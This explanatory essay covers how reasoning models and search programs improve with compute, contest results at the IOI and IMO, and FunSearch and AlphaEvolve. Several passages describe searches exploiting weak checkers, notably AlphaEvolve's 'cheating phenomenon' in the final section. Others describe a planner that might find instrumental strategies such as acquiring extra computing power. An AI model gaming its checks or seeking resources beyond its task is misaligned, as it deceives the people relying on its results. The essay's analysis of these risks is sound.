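In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break difficult steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On AIME, a 15-problem American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on average. o1 solved 74% with a single answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scorer chose among 1,000. Developers can therefore combine a longer chain of thought with best-of-N sampling.

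OpenAI gave few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which learned through outcome-based training, reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases, and rewarded correct results. A second reward, with the same weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in the right format, but neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

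The training algorithm scores each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and all have the right format, a group with 4 correct answers out of 16 has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. A useless detour in a correct answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many questions, the habits that lead to correct answers more often than others should be reinforced most.

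If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the group gives no information about what works. When the model solves a question 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, by the same formula as for best-of-N sampling. Outcome-based training therefore also needs a checker and questions that the model can already solve occasionally.

Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned reward models to score either whole answers or single steps in reasoning tasks, because the model being trained tends to exploit them over a long run. They did use reward models to train the later model R1 on general requests, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

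R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking a vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew steadily to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although nothing rewarded length directly. Both accuracy and length jumped when the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training.

R1-Zero's training fits Sutton's lesson. Developers usually first train a model to imitate good human answers, but Guo and colleagues skipped this stage because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. When they later added a few thousand examples in a conversational, human style to make the output more readable, the score on AIME fell from 77.9% to 59.0%, a drop they attribute to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning brought the finished model, R1, to 79.8%, but on a Chinese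 mathematics competition it scored 78.8%, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. The lesson fits the whole system less well, since R1-Zero started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, presumably written mostly by people.

Guo and colleagues removed a restriction on method but kept the scope narrow. Whatever R1 learned about solving problems, it could only write text, without a search engine or even a calculator. They described this as a weakness, thought tools would not be hard to add, and expected to fix it in the next version.

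### In what sense a chain of thought is search

In a chain of thought, a single network can propose candidates, test them and give up on them. Unlike AlphaZero, it has no separate program that keeps a tree of positions and counts visits. The network also determines how long the chain continues. Guo and colleagues contrast R1 with majority voting and Monte Carlo tree search because it uses fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. It still sometimes uses too many on easy ones.

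Achille and Soatto give an example in which a model finds the largest solution of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 = 0. The model recalls a theorem that any whole-number solution must divide 120, which leaves 32 candidates, including negative numbers. It tries 1 and −1, which fail, and then 2, which works. It then divides the polynomial by x − 2, whereas a system that only generated and discarded candidates would try the rest of the list. The division leaves x² + 7x − 60, which factors into (x + 12)(x − 5), so the largest solution is 5.

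Researchers in AI safety disagree about which part of this behaviour matters. Some say reasoning models generate attempts and discard the failures, with the prompt or an outside checker determining what counts as a failure. They contrast this with top-down search, which uses a problem's constraints to rule out whole classes of answers before trying any. Others argue that a model doing better when it thinks for longer does not show that the network contains an explicit goal that its search pursues and that somebody could replace. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can also redirect it by changing the prompt.

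The disagreement matters for how far search can spread beyond mathematics and code. Generating and discarding whole answers requires a reliable checker and attempts that take little time or money. A company can't run 10,000 sales campaigns and keep the best one, for example. A system that divides a problem into parts and solves them separately needs far fewer attempts (40 instead of 10,000 in the four-step example above), so it could plan in areas where each attempt is slow or expensive.

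Top-down planning should also find instrumental strategies more easily. The planner in the invented sales forecast example could draw four-step plans at random and come across one that obtains extra computing power. If it works backwards from the goal instead, it treats a shortage of computing power as a problem and looks directly for actions that solve it. This makes no difference if its list of actions contains none that would help, but if the planner can write and run scripts, a top-down search would probably find one sooner.

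The model showed both kinds of behaviour when solving the equation. It tested numbers one by one, but a theorem had already shortened the list, and the division made the remaining tests unnecessary. I would not treat such transcripts as strong evidence about the underlying computation because, as Achille and Soatto note, a model can sometimes reach the correct result when its chain of thought consists only of dots. Still, the narrowing in their example makes it risky to assume that the computation brute force requires will confine reasoning models to easily checked tasks.

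### Returns that shrink with spending

The charts that OpenAI published with o1 show accuracy on AIME rising fairly steadily with computation, both in training and when answering. The computation scale is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation. Choosing among 1,000 answers instead of giving one raised the average score from 11.1 to 13.9 problems out of 15.

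Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared the slopes of the two charts in October 2025. A hundred times as much test-time compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later chart that included o3, o1's successor, suggested that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. On these figures, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises accuracy about as much as letting the model think for three times as long. Ord concludes that the main benefit of this training has been to let models use much longer chains of thought productively.

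At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra computation, because it was such a small part of training. If it uses 1% as much computation as the rest of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once it uses as much as the rest, as Ord thinks it did for xAI's Grok 4 by July 2025, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Longer thinking has a different disadvantage, because the developer has to pay for the extra computation every time the model answers.

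Ord therefore expected progress from more computation to slow down. His comparison of the slopes is more convincing than this forecast. He had to read the slopes from charts that gave no amounts of computation and mostly covered a single exam, and the charts don't show how much developers could gain by making training more efficient. Transformer's 2026 report is another reason for caution, because it found little hard evidence that larger models would soon stop improving.

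Since 2024, researchers have found ways to get more out of test-time compute, but they have not found a single best method. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, after its developers had tuned the search. A model with seven billion parameters beat o1 and R1 on these problems and on AIME. The best method depended on the model, the scorer used to judge each step and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compares methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best in every case, but for a given type of model the best result improved steadily as the compute budget grew. These results come from problems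 with known answers, and they provide little evidence about tasks for which a small model lacks the knowledge.

High computing costs could weaken or strengthen the argument about scope. They limit how much search a developer can pay for, which makes rare plans harder to find. But if the next gain from longer thinking costs several times as much as the last, giving the model a new tool may be a cheaper way to improve it.

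### When a wider search chooses worse answers

A search can also do worse with more candidates, even if computation is free. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain this by the way a search treats errors in scoring. Suppose that a checker gives each candidate a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, with standard deviation σ. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low. But the search keeps the highest score, and the highest of many scores tends to belong to a candidate with a lucky error. Among N wrong candidates of equal quality, the luckiest one is overrated by about

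σ × √(2 ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is 2.1σ for 10 candidates, 3.0σ for 100 and 4.3σ for 10,000. (The approximation is somewhat high for small numbers. The exact average for 100 candidates is about 2.5σ.)

Now suppose there is also one correct candidate, whose true quality is higher by Δ. Its score includes only one draw of the random error, so on average it is not overrated. The highest-scoring wrong candidate will usually beat it when σ × √(2 ln N) exceeds Δ, which happens once N exceeds e^(Δ²/2σ²). If Δ is three times σ, the limit is about 90 wrong candidates. Halving the error makes Δ six times σ and raises the limit to about 66 million. Improving the checker therefore helps far more than widening the search.

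Dalal and colleagues tested this with beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their first checker was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. With this checker, going from a single candidate per step to a beam of four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With a process reward model as the checker, the same change raised the accuracy of all three by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

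The drops are suggestive but not much larger than the measurement uncertainty. The accuracy that fell by 5.4 points had a standard error of 3.4 points at the wider setting. Individual cases do show the mechanism. Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 questions that one model answered correctly without search but wrongly with it, and the wrong solution consistently had the better score. In one of them, the wrong step's score was better by 0.009 points.

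Their formula also assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the model generates. If correct candidates keep appearing at a constant rate and the checker makes the same kind of random error, it will overrate some correct candidates too, and a wider search will make the chosen answer more likely to be correct. Dalal and colleagues accept that several correct candidates would make a wide search safer than their limit implies. For more search to do lasting harm in this setting, the checker's errors have to favour a particular kind of wrong answer, such as the very short solutions that Snell and colleagues found, because a wider search is then more likely to find answers of that kind.

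The same mathematics can make a search look more successful than it is. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) found in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* that the highest scores from a reward model closely follow the upper end of a normal distribution. The expected best score among N answers is then μ + σE(N), where μ and σ describe that distribution and E(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. They use this to estimate, from a few samples, the best score that a large budget would reach from a given partial answer. Their method tries several partial answers briefly, then spends the rest of the budget on the most promising one. It achieved higher scores than best-of-N sampling with the same computation. But those scores came from the reward model, and the best score would rise with N even if the answers' scores differed only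 because of scoring errors.

A search can exploit a weak checker even when its scope is narrow. The searches that found padded or unusually short solutions could only write mathematics, yet they still produced answers that scored well without being good. In a system that can take more kinds of action, the same search for high scores could favour actions that raise the score without completing the task.

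Developers also have a reason to add such actions, because many tasks have no program that can check the result. Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, where they used human examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They suggest that future models could use compilers and search engines while reasoning, and even test their conclusions with chemical or biological reagents. Each of these tools would make answers easier to check by letting the system act on more of the world, so a developer could widen the system's scope just to find out which answers are right.

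## Programming and mathematics contests: hand-written strategies against general models

Contest organisers supply a grader that can tell whether an answer is right, which most tasks lack. Developers can therefore change how a system searches without giving it more information. Since 2024 they have done this at the two best-known school Olympiads, in programming and in mathematics, first with systems that relied on procedures designed for the contest and later with more general models.

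### OpenAI's procedure for the 2024 programming Olympiad

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs for six problems over two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with different limits on the input, so a slow program can still earn the points for small inputs. Students may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

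OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1. OpenAI's researchers gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then designed by hand a five-step procedure for choosing which 50 programs to submit (*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, 2025).

1. Division. The developers made a separate version of each problem for every subtask, deleting whatever concerned the other subtasks, and had the model write 10,000 programs for each version.
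2. Test inputs. The model wrote small programs that generate random inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The procedure kept an input if at least 75% of the checking programs accepted it, and collected 256 of them per subtask.
3. Clustering. The procedure ran every candidate on these inputs and put candidates with identical outputs into the same cluster, since submitting two programs that behave alike wastes a submission.
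4. Reranking. Each candidate got a score from a learned scoring function, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the contest's public examples. A cluster's score was the average over its members, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. The developers tuned these weights by simulating earlier Olympiads.
5. Submission. Starting with the hardest subtask, the procedure took the subtasks in turn and submitted the best candidate from the best cluster. Once a program had earned full marks on an easier subtask, the procedure threw out candidates for harder versions that disagreed with it.

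The designers built a good deal of knowledge about the IOI into the system, such as the fact that a hard subtask often contains an easier one. They restricted the system's method but did not change the organisers' task.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. OpenAI also calculated that the system would have scored 362.14 with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The procedure therefore lost 149 points by failing to select the best programs the model had written.

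### o3 with a much simpler rule

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems. o3 had much more reinforcement learning and no procedure specific to the IOI. It saw each whole problem in a single prompt and wrote 1,024 answers, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, about 36 points above the gold threshold, within the same limit of 50 submissions. For a problem with five subtasks, o1-ioi would have needed 50,000 programs at the stated 10,000 per subtask. (Elsewhere in the same paper OpenAI gives 10,000 per problem, which is still ten times as many as o3 wrote.)

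The order was the same on Codeforces, a programming contest website that rates participants on a scale similar to Elo. OpenAI simulated contests that took place after the models' training data ended. o1 reached a rating of 1673, and the extra training on programming problems raised this to 1807. Rejecting every program that failed the public examples raised it to 2092, and the full hand-written procedure raised it to 2214. That rejection rule was the crudest part of the procedure, but it contributed 285 of the 407 points, while clustering and reranking together contributed 122. o3 reached 2724, higher than 99.8% of participants and 510 points above the hand-written procedure. On an Elo scale, a lead of that size means finishing ahead about 95% of the time.

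o3 also checked its work in a way that nobody had written into a procedure for it. On problems where correctness was hard to confirm, it often wrote a second program that simply tried every possibility. Such a program is easy to get right, but it is too slow for the contest's large inputs. o3 ran both programs on small inputs and compared the results. In one case it generated random strings of one to four letters, solved each by brute force, and found no mismatch with its fast program.

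Checking against a brute-force program, which supplies correct answers for small cases, is a better test than the one in o1-ioi's procedure. The inputs generated there came without correct answers, so they could show which programs agreed with each other but not which were right. o1-ioi could also write and run code in a closed environment, so this ability was not new in o3. OpenAI attributes o3's habit of checking its programs this way to reinforcement learning, but it has published too little about o3's training for outsiders to confirm that the data contained no examples of such checking.

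### What else changed between the two systems

OpenAI concludes that the techniques o3 learned eliminated the need for hand-written clustering and selection. The scores fit this conclusion, but o3 and o1-ioi differed in more than strategy. o3 had more training, and the version tested on the IOI problems was later than the one tested on Codeforces and had more recent training data. The IOI problems were newer than that data, and OpenAI found no copies of them when it searched. Still, o1-ioi competed live, while o3 was tested after the event, when developers are free to try more than one selection rule.

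OpenAI also reports no score for o3 with the hand-written procedure, or for o1-ioi with o3's simple rule. The procedure might have added another 50 points to o3's score, or none. The results show that a better-trained model with a crude rule can beat a weaker one with an elaborate rule, but not that the elaborate rule had become useless.

On Codeforces, o3 used a learned scoring function in addition to its chain of thought. The function ranked 1,162 answers to each problem, and OpenAI allowed up to ten submissions. On one fairly easy problem, only nine of the 1,162 answers were correct, so ten submissions chosen at random would have included a correct one about 8% of the time. With the ranking, o3 solved it. The function was not hand-written, but it was a checker outside the model, so the rating of 2724 measures the model and the function together.

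### A hand-written procedure that still earned gold

A year later, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA showed that a hand-written procedure could still do a lot for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, on the problems of the 2025 IOI. Their procedure, GenCluster, follows o1-ioi's steps closely, with 5,000 programs per subtask, and differs mainly in how it ranks the clusters. It takes the program with the longest reasoning from each cluster and enters it in a tournament, in which the model compares it with the programs of ten other clusters chosen at random. Programs from clusters with more wins are submitted first.

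GenCluster scored 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The selection step was decisive, since choosing at random from the same pool of programs scored 300.10. Ranking clusters by a majority vote over their outputs scored only 314.22, because correct programs were again too rare.

Choosing the 50 programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, worse than choosing at random. Almost exactly the same rule had been good enough for o3, so whether a simple rule suffices depends on the model. The hand-written procedure added about 150 points for a model that needed it. This fits the pattern Sutton described. OpenAI's system had scored 533.29 on the same problems, sixth among the human contestants, but OpenAI has not disclosed its method, so it is unclear how much of that system people designed by hand.

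GenCluster's gold came from a single run at the largest setting, which used 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and another 7.3 billion for the tournament. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a method that needs less compute. A smaller NVIDIA model scored 439.28 by using the judge's verdicts on earlier submissions in later attempts, and 507.66 with a larger budget.

NVIDIA made further use of such feedback for the 2026 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and the loop submits ten that differ from one another. It then shows the model the best score so far on each subtask, along with three earlier programs. The developers no longer split the problem up by subtask, and the model decides which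 subtasks to work on. On the 2025 problems, the larger of the two models improved from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. GenCorrect writes at most 6,000 programs for the whole contest, whereas GenCluster wrote about 195,000. Ficek and colleagues attribute a substantial saving to dropping the division into subtasks, but it accounts for only part of the difference because the models also differ.

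For the live 2026 contest, the team added a final round specific to the contest. It generated 1,000 programs per problem and chose among them with a more elaborate procedure, using tests that the model wrote. The system scored 535.4, above the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best student's 498.27. NVIDIA believes this is the first time an AI system has beaten every human contestant on an IOI problem set. The run followed the contest's time limits, internet ban and 50-submission limit, but it was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. It used up to 760 GPUs at once.

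Afterwards the team ran the ordinary loop, without the additions to the last round, five times on the same problems. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The live result falls within that range, so the contest-specific work may have added very little. The loop is still a human design, though a much simpler one than o1-ioi's.

The benefit of specialised training is less clear. NVIDIA trained its larger model on solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general open model. In single attempts at the 2025 problems, the specialised model earned 59.4% of the points and GLM-5.2 earned 66.0%. This is weak evidence that the general model was stronger, because GLM-5.2 dates from 2026 and may have been trained on those problems, whereas NVIDIA had removed them from its training data.

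### AlphaProof and the formal language

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, with seven points for each complete proof. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for the other problems. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

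*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in the formal language Lean. The current state of a proof (what has been established and what remains) serves as the board, and a tactic, a short command that carries out one logical step, serves as the move. A network suggests promising tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Each tactic subtracts one point, so the search favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proofs, the search values the position by the part with the longest proof ahead of it, because that part decides whether the attempt succeeds. Lean has no short list of legal moves as chess does, so the network writes tactics as text and Lean tries to run them.

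AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. Another model then translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones for reinforcement learning. Bad translations were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any formal statement. The reinforcement learning took the equivalent of about 80,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips.

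Hubert and colleagues also measured how much extra computation helps on each new problem. Increasing AlphaProof's search 360-fold, from two chip-minutes to twelve chip-hours, raised the share of problems solved by over ten percentage points in two test sets. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it sees the question by training on variants of it. This raised the share solved by another 15 points in both sets and took up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

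At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five students solved. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the proofs under the IMO's rules.

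Experts still had to translate the problems into Lean by hand before the systems could start. Geometry needed a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, because Lean's library covered Olympiad geometry poorly. AlphaGeometry 2 proved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation, but some of AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

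### Ordinary proofs in 2025

A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini worked without Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the four and a half hours of each session. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, and IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs. The system explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can combine them before it answers.

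OpenAI's experimental reasoning model also scored 35. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not entered the contest officially and ran its model on the problems itself. Former medallists graded the proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a post quoted by The Independent that the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. The IMO did not verify these conditions or Google's. Its coordinators confirmed that Google's proofs were correct but did not inspect the system that produced them.

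The jump from silver to gold was smaller than it looks. The 2024 systems missed gold by one point, and the 2025 models solved one more problem on a different exam. The working conditions changed more, from days of computing with human translators to one exam session without them. Gemini still had some contest-specific help. Google had trained this version on additional theorem-proving data, given it good solutions to mathematics problems, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. These aids took much less human effort than translating each problem into Lean, and they did not limit what the model could try.

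Giving up Lean also removed an exact check on proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Without it, a system working in ordinary prose has to evaluate its own arguments during the search.

### Perfect scores and weaker models in 2026

The 2026 contest directly tested how well such self-judgement works. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, based on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models, that searched for proofs guided by a model that scored them. The official human graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold threshold. It earned full marks on four problems, whose proofs it had finished within 76 minutes, and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The internal scorer's ratings stayed close to those of an independent panel of models throughout the run, but both gave credit to proofs for Problems 3 and 6 that the official graders largely rejected. Agreement between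 models was therefore a poor guide to correctness on the two problems the system could not solve.

Stronger systems solved all six problems, according to their developers. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an agency report in The Straits Times, says that Huawei's system Celia and a model from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, each scored the full 42 points. Only seven of the 666 students did as well. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules banned human help and the organisers graded the answers.

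In the same report Deedy Das, an investor, said that he had given the problems to four other leading systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) adds that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those four. Given the experience with Problems 3 and 6, this grading method is a reason to give the unofficial perfect scores less weight than the official ones. None of these reports describes how the systems worked, so they provide little evidence about hand-written strategies.

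*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence about strategies because its experiment kept the model fixed and changed the harness, the software around it. The researchers ran five models on the six problems, in each provider's coding agent and in their own harness, AutoFyn, which was the same for every model. They awarded seven points for a complete proof and nothing otherwise. Each proof was audited by a leading model that had not written it, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The open model GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points in its provider's agent to 32.0 in AutoFyn, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both.

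As with GenCluster, the scaffolding helped a weaker model a great deal. Because the contest has a maximum score, the results cannot show whether scaffolding would also help the strongest model. The researchers were also testing their own product. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs, whichever harness was used.

### What the contest rules kept in place

In each contest, the restrictions that lost were on method. At the IOI, they were the division into subtasks and the hand-tuned clustering and ranking, which o3 did without and which NVIDIA simplified a year after GenCluster. At the IMO, they were the formal language and the human translation that came with it. A model writing ordinary prose can write many things that a Lean prover can't, so its plan space grew, but its scope did not, because the contest still required only a written proof and people still marked it.

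One limit in the IOI comparison is closer to a limit on scope. The rules cap how many times a contestant may submit to the official grader, and when OpenAI raised that cap from 50 to 10,000, o1-ioi's score rose from 213 to 362. No refinement of the hand-written procedure raised the score nearly as much. Anyone who cared only about o1-ioi's score would have wanted the cap lifted, which is the kind of pressure that the safety worry predicts. But o3 scored above 362 with the cap in place, so better learning made up for the limit, and AI systems could reach gold without the IOI relaxing its rules.

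Lifting other limits would have raised scores without making the systems better at solving problems. o3 attempted the 2024 IOI problems after the contest was over, so with internet access it could have looked for published solutions. The ban on doing so only reflects the contest's purpose, which is to test problem-solving.

The contests give almost no information about whether strong searchers like these would respect the ban without enforcement. The developers report no attempts to get around the rules, but they were reporting scores and had little reason to look for such attempts. Both o1-ioi and o3 could write and run programs, which can make many other actions possible when nothing confines them. OpenAI ran their code in a closed environment, and the 2026 IOI rules allowed code to run locally but without internet access. The contests do show that a narrow scope need not reduce performance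 when somebody enforces it from outside.

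## General models that write narrow search programs

For many open problems in mathematics, nobody knows the best answer, but a short program can measure how good any proposed answer is. Since 2023, developers have had language models write programs that search for good answers to such problems, instead of having the models propose answers directly. The model can draw on everything it learned in training to write a program, which does one task and can run without the model.

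### The loop in FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system of this kind. A person supplies the checker, here an ordinary program, and usually a skeleton, which is a program with one function left to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps.

1. Sampling. FunSearch picks two of the programs it has stored, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt in order of score.
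2. Writing. The language model writes a further version of the function.
3. Scoring. The checker runs the new program and scores its output. FunSearch discards programs that run too long, use too much memory or produce something invalid.
4. Storing. The surviving programs go into the store, from which FunSearch draws later prompts.

FunSearch divides its stored programs into separate groups called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining islands. The language model isn't trained during a run, so all the progress is in the stored programs.

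The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 points. The grid wraps round at its edges, and three different points are on a line when their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch began with a function that ranked all points equally and found one that produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions.

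Only four of 140 runs found it, so a researcher would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of finding it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew around a million samples from the model for their results, typically with 15 machines generating programs and 150 ordinary processors scoring them. They chose a fast model over a better, slower one.

The skeleton is a method restriction that helped. It may rule out some good programs, but it let the model spend its attempts on the hard part instead of rewriting existing code. Another restriction came from the search itself. On a related problem, about how fast the largest cap set grows with each added dimension, FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on the growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated certain groups of digits symmetrically, and then searched only for symmetric solutions. This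 much smaller search raised the bound to 2.2202, still well below the best upper bound of 2.756. Sutton's warning is about knowledge that researchers bring with them, but they had learned about this symmetry from a search.

FunSearch also wrote a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. With 100,000 simulated items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. FunSearch's rule takes the size of an item and the space left in each bin and returns a score for each bin, so it can only pick bins, even though a general language model wrote it.

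### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

FunSearch improved 10 to 20 lines of Python at a time. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples from the language model where FunSearch needed millions, and it can use around 100 hours of computing to score a single candidate. Unlike FunSearch, it also improves with a stronger language model. In the system's diagram, a human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?", which is close to the distinction between scope and method.

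Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. Multiplying 1,024×1,024 matrices takes five rounds of either 4×4 method, so AlphaEvolve's needs (48/49)^5, or about 90%, as many multiplications as Strassen's.

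AlphaEvolve searched for the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by improving a standard numerical program that looks for such methods. It made 15 successive changes to the program, including new ways of adding random noise. The checker ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number, so that only exact methods counted.

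Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, used the same approach on most of the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve writes search programs, each of which gets the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several.

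The team also measured the effect of extra spending on one of the easier problems, improving the best published bound for an inequality. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the bound much sooner than runs with two, but made more calls to the model in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, at a fifteenth to a thirtieth of the price per token, so it beat the bound for a few dollars, roughly a tenth of the cost. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate solutions. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

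AlphaEvolve always did much better with a user who was an expert on the problem. On a problem about small sets with a certain geometric property, it did poorly until the researchers told it how small a set was possible. It then improved at once and eventually matched that size, although nobody had told it how to build such a set.

Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which unstated constraints and scoring methods would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Much of the human effort has moved from writing the solution to writing the checker.

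Others have since adopted the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. AlphaEvolve is also now a commercial product. Customers supply working code and the measures by which to improve it, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that does calculations on encrypted data using Google's AI chips.

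### High scores that meant something else

In some experiments AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the checker instead of solutions, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes arose because the checker tested only certain points for a condition that has to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. Suppose a checker tests a function at the 1,000 points x = 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at every one of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes every test even though it is negative on half the interval. Other loopholes arose when the set-up relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. A search could also get stuck on trivial solutions that scored well enough to persist, and the team had to redesign the checker to avoid them.

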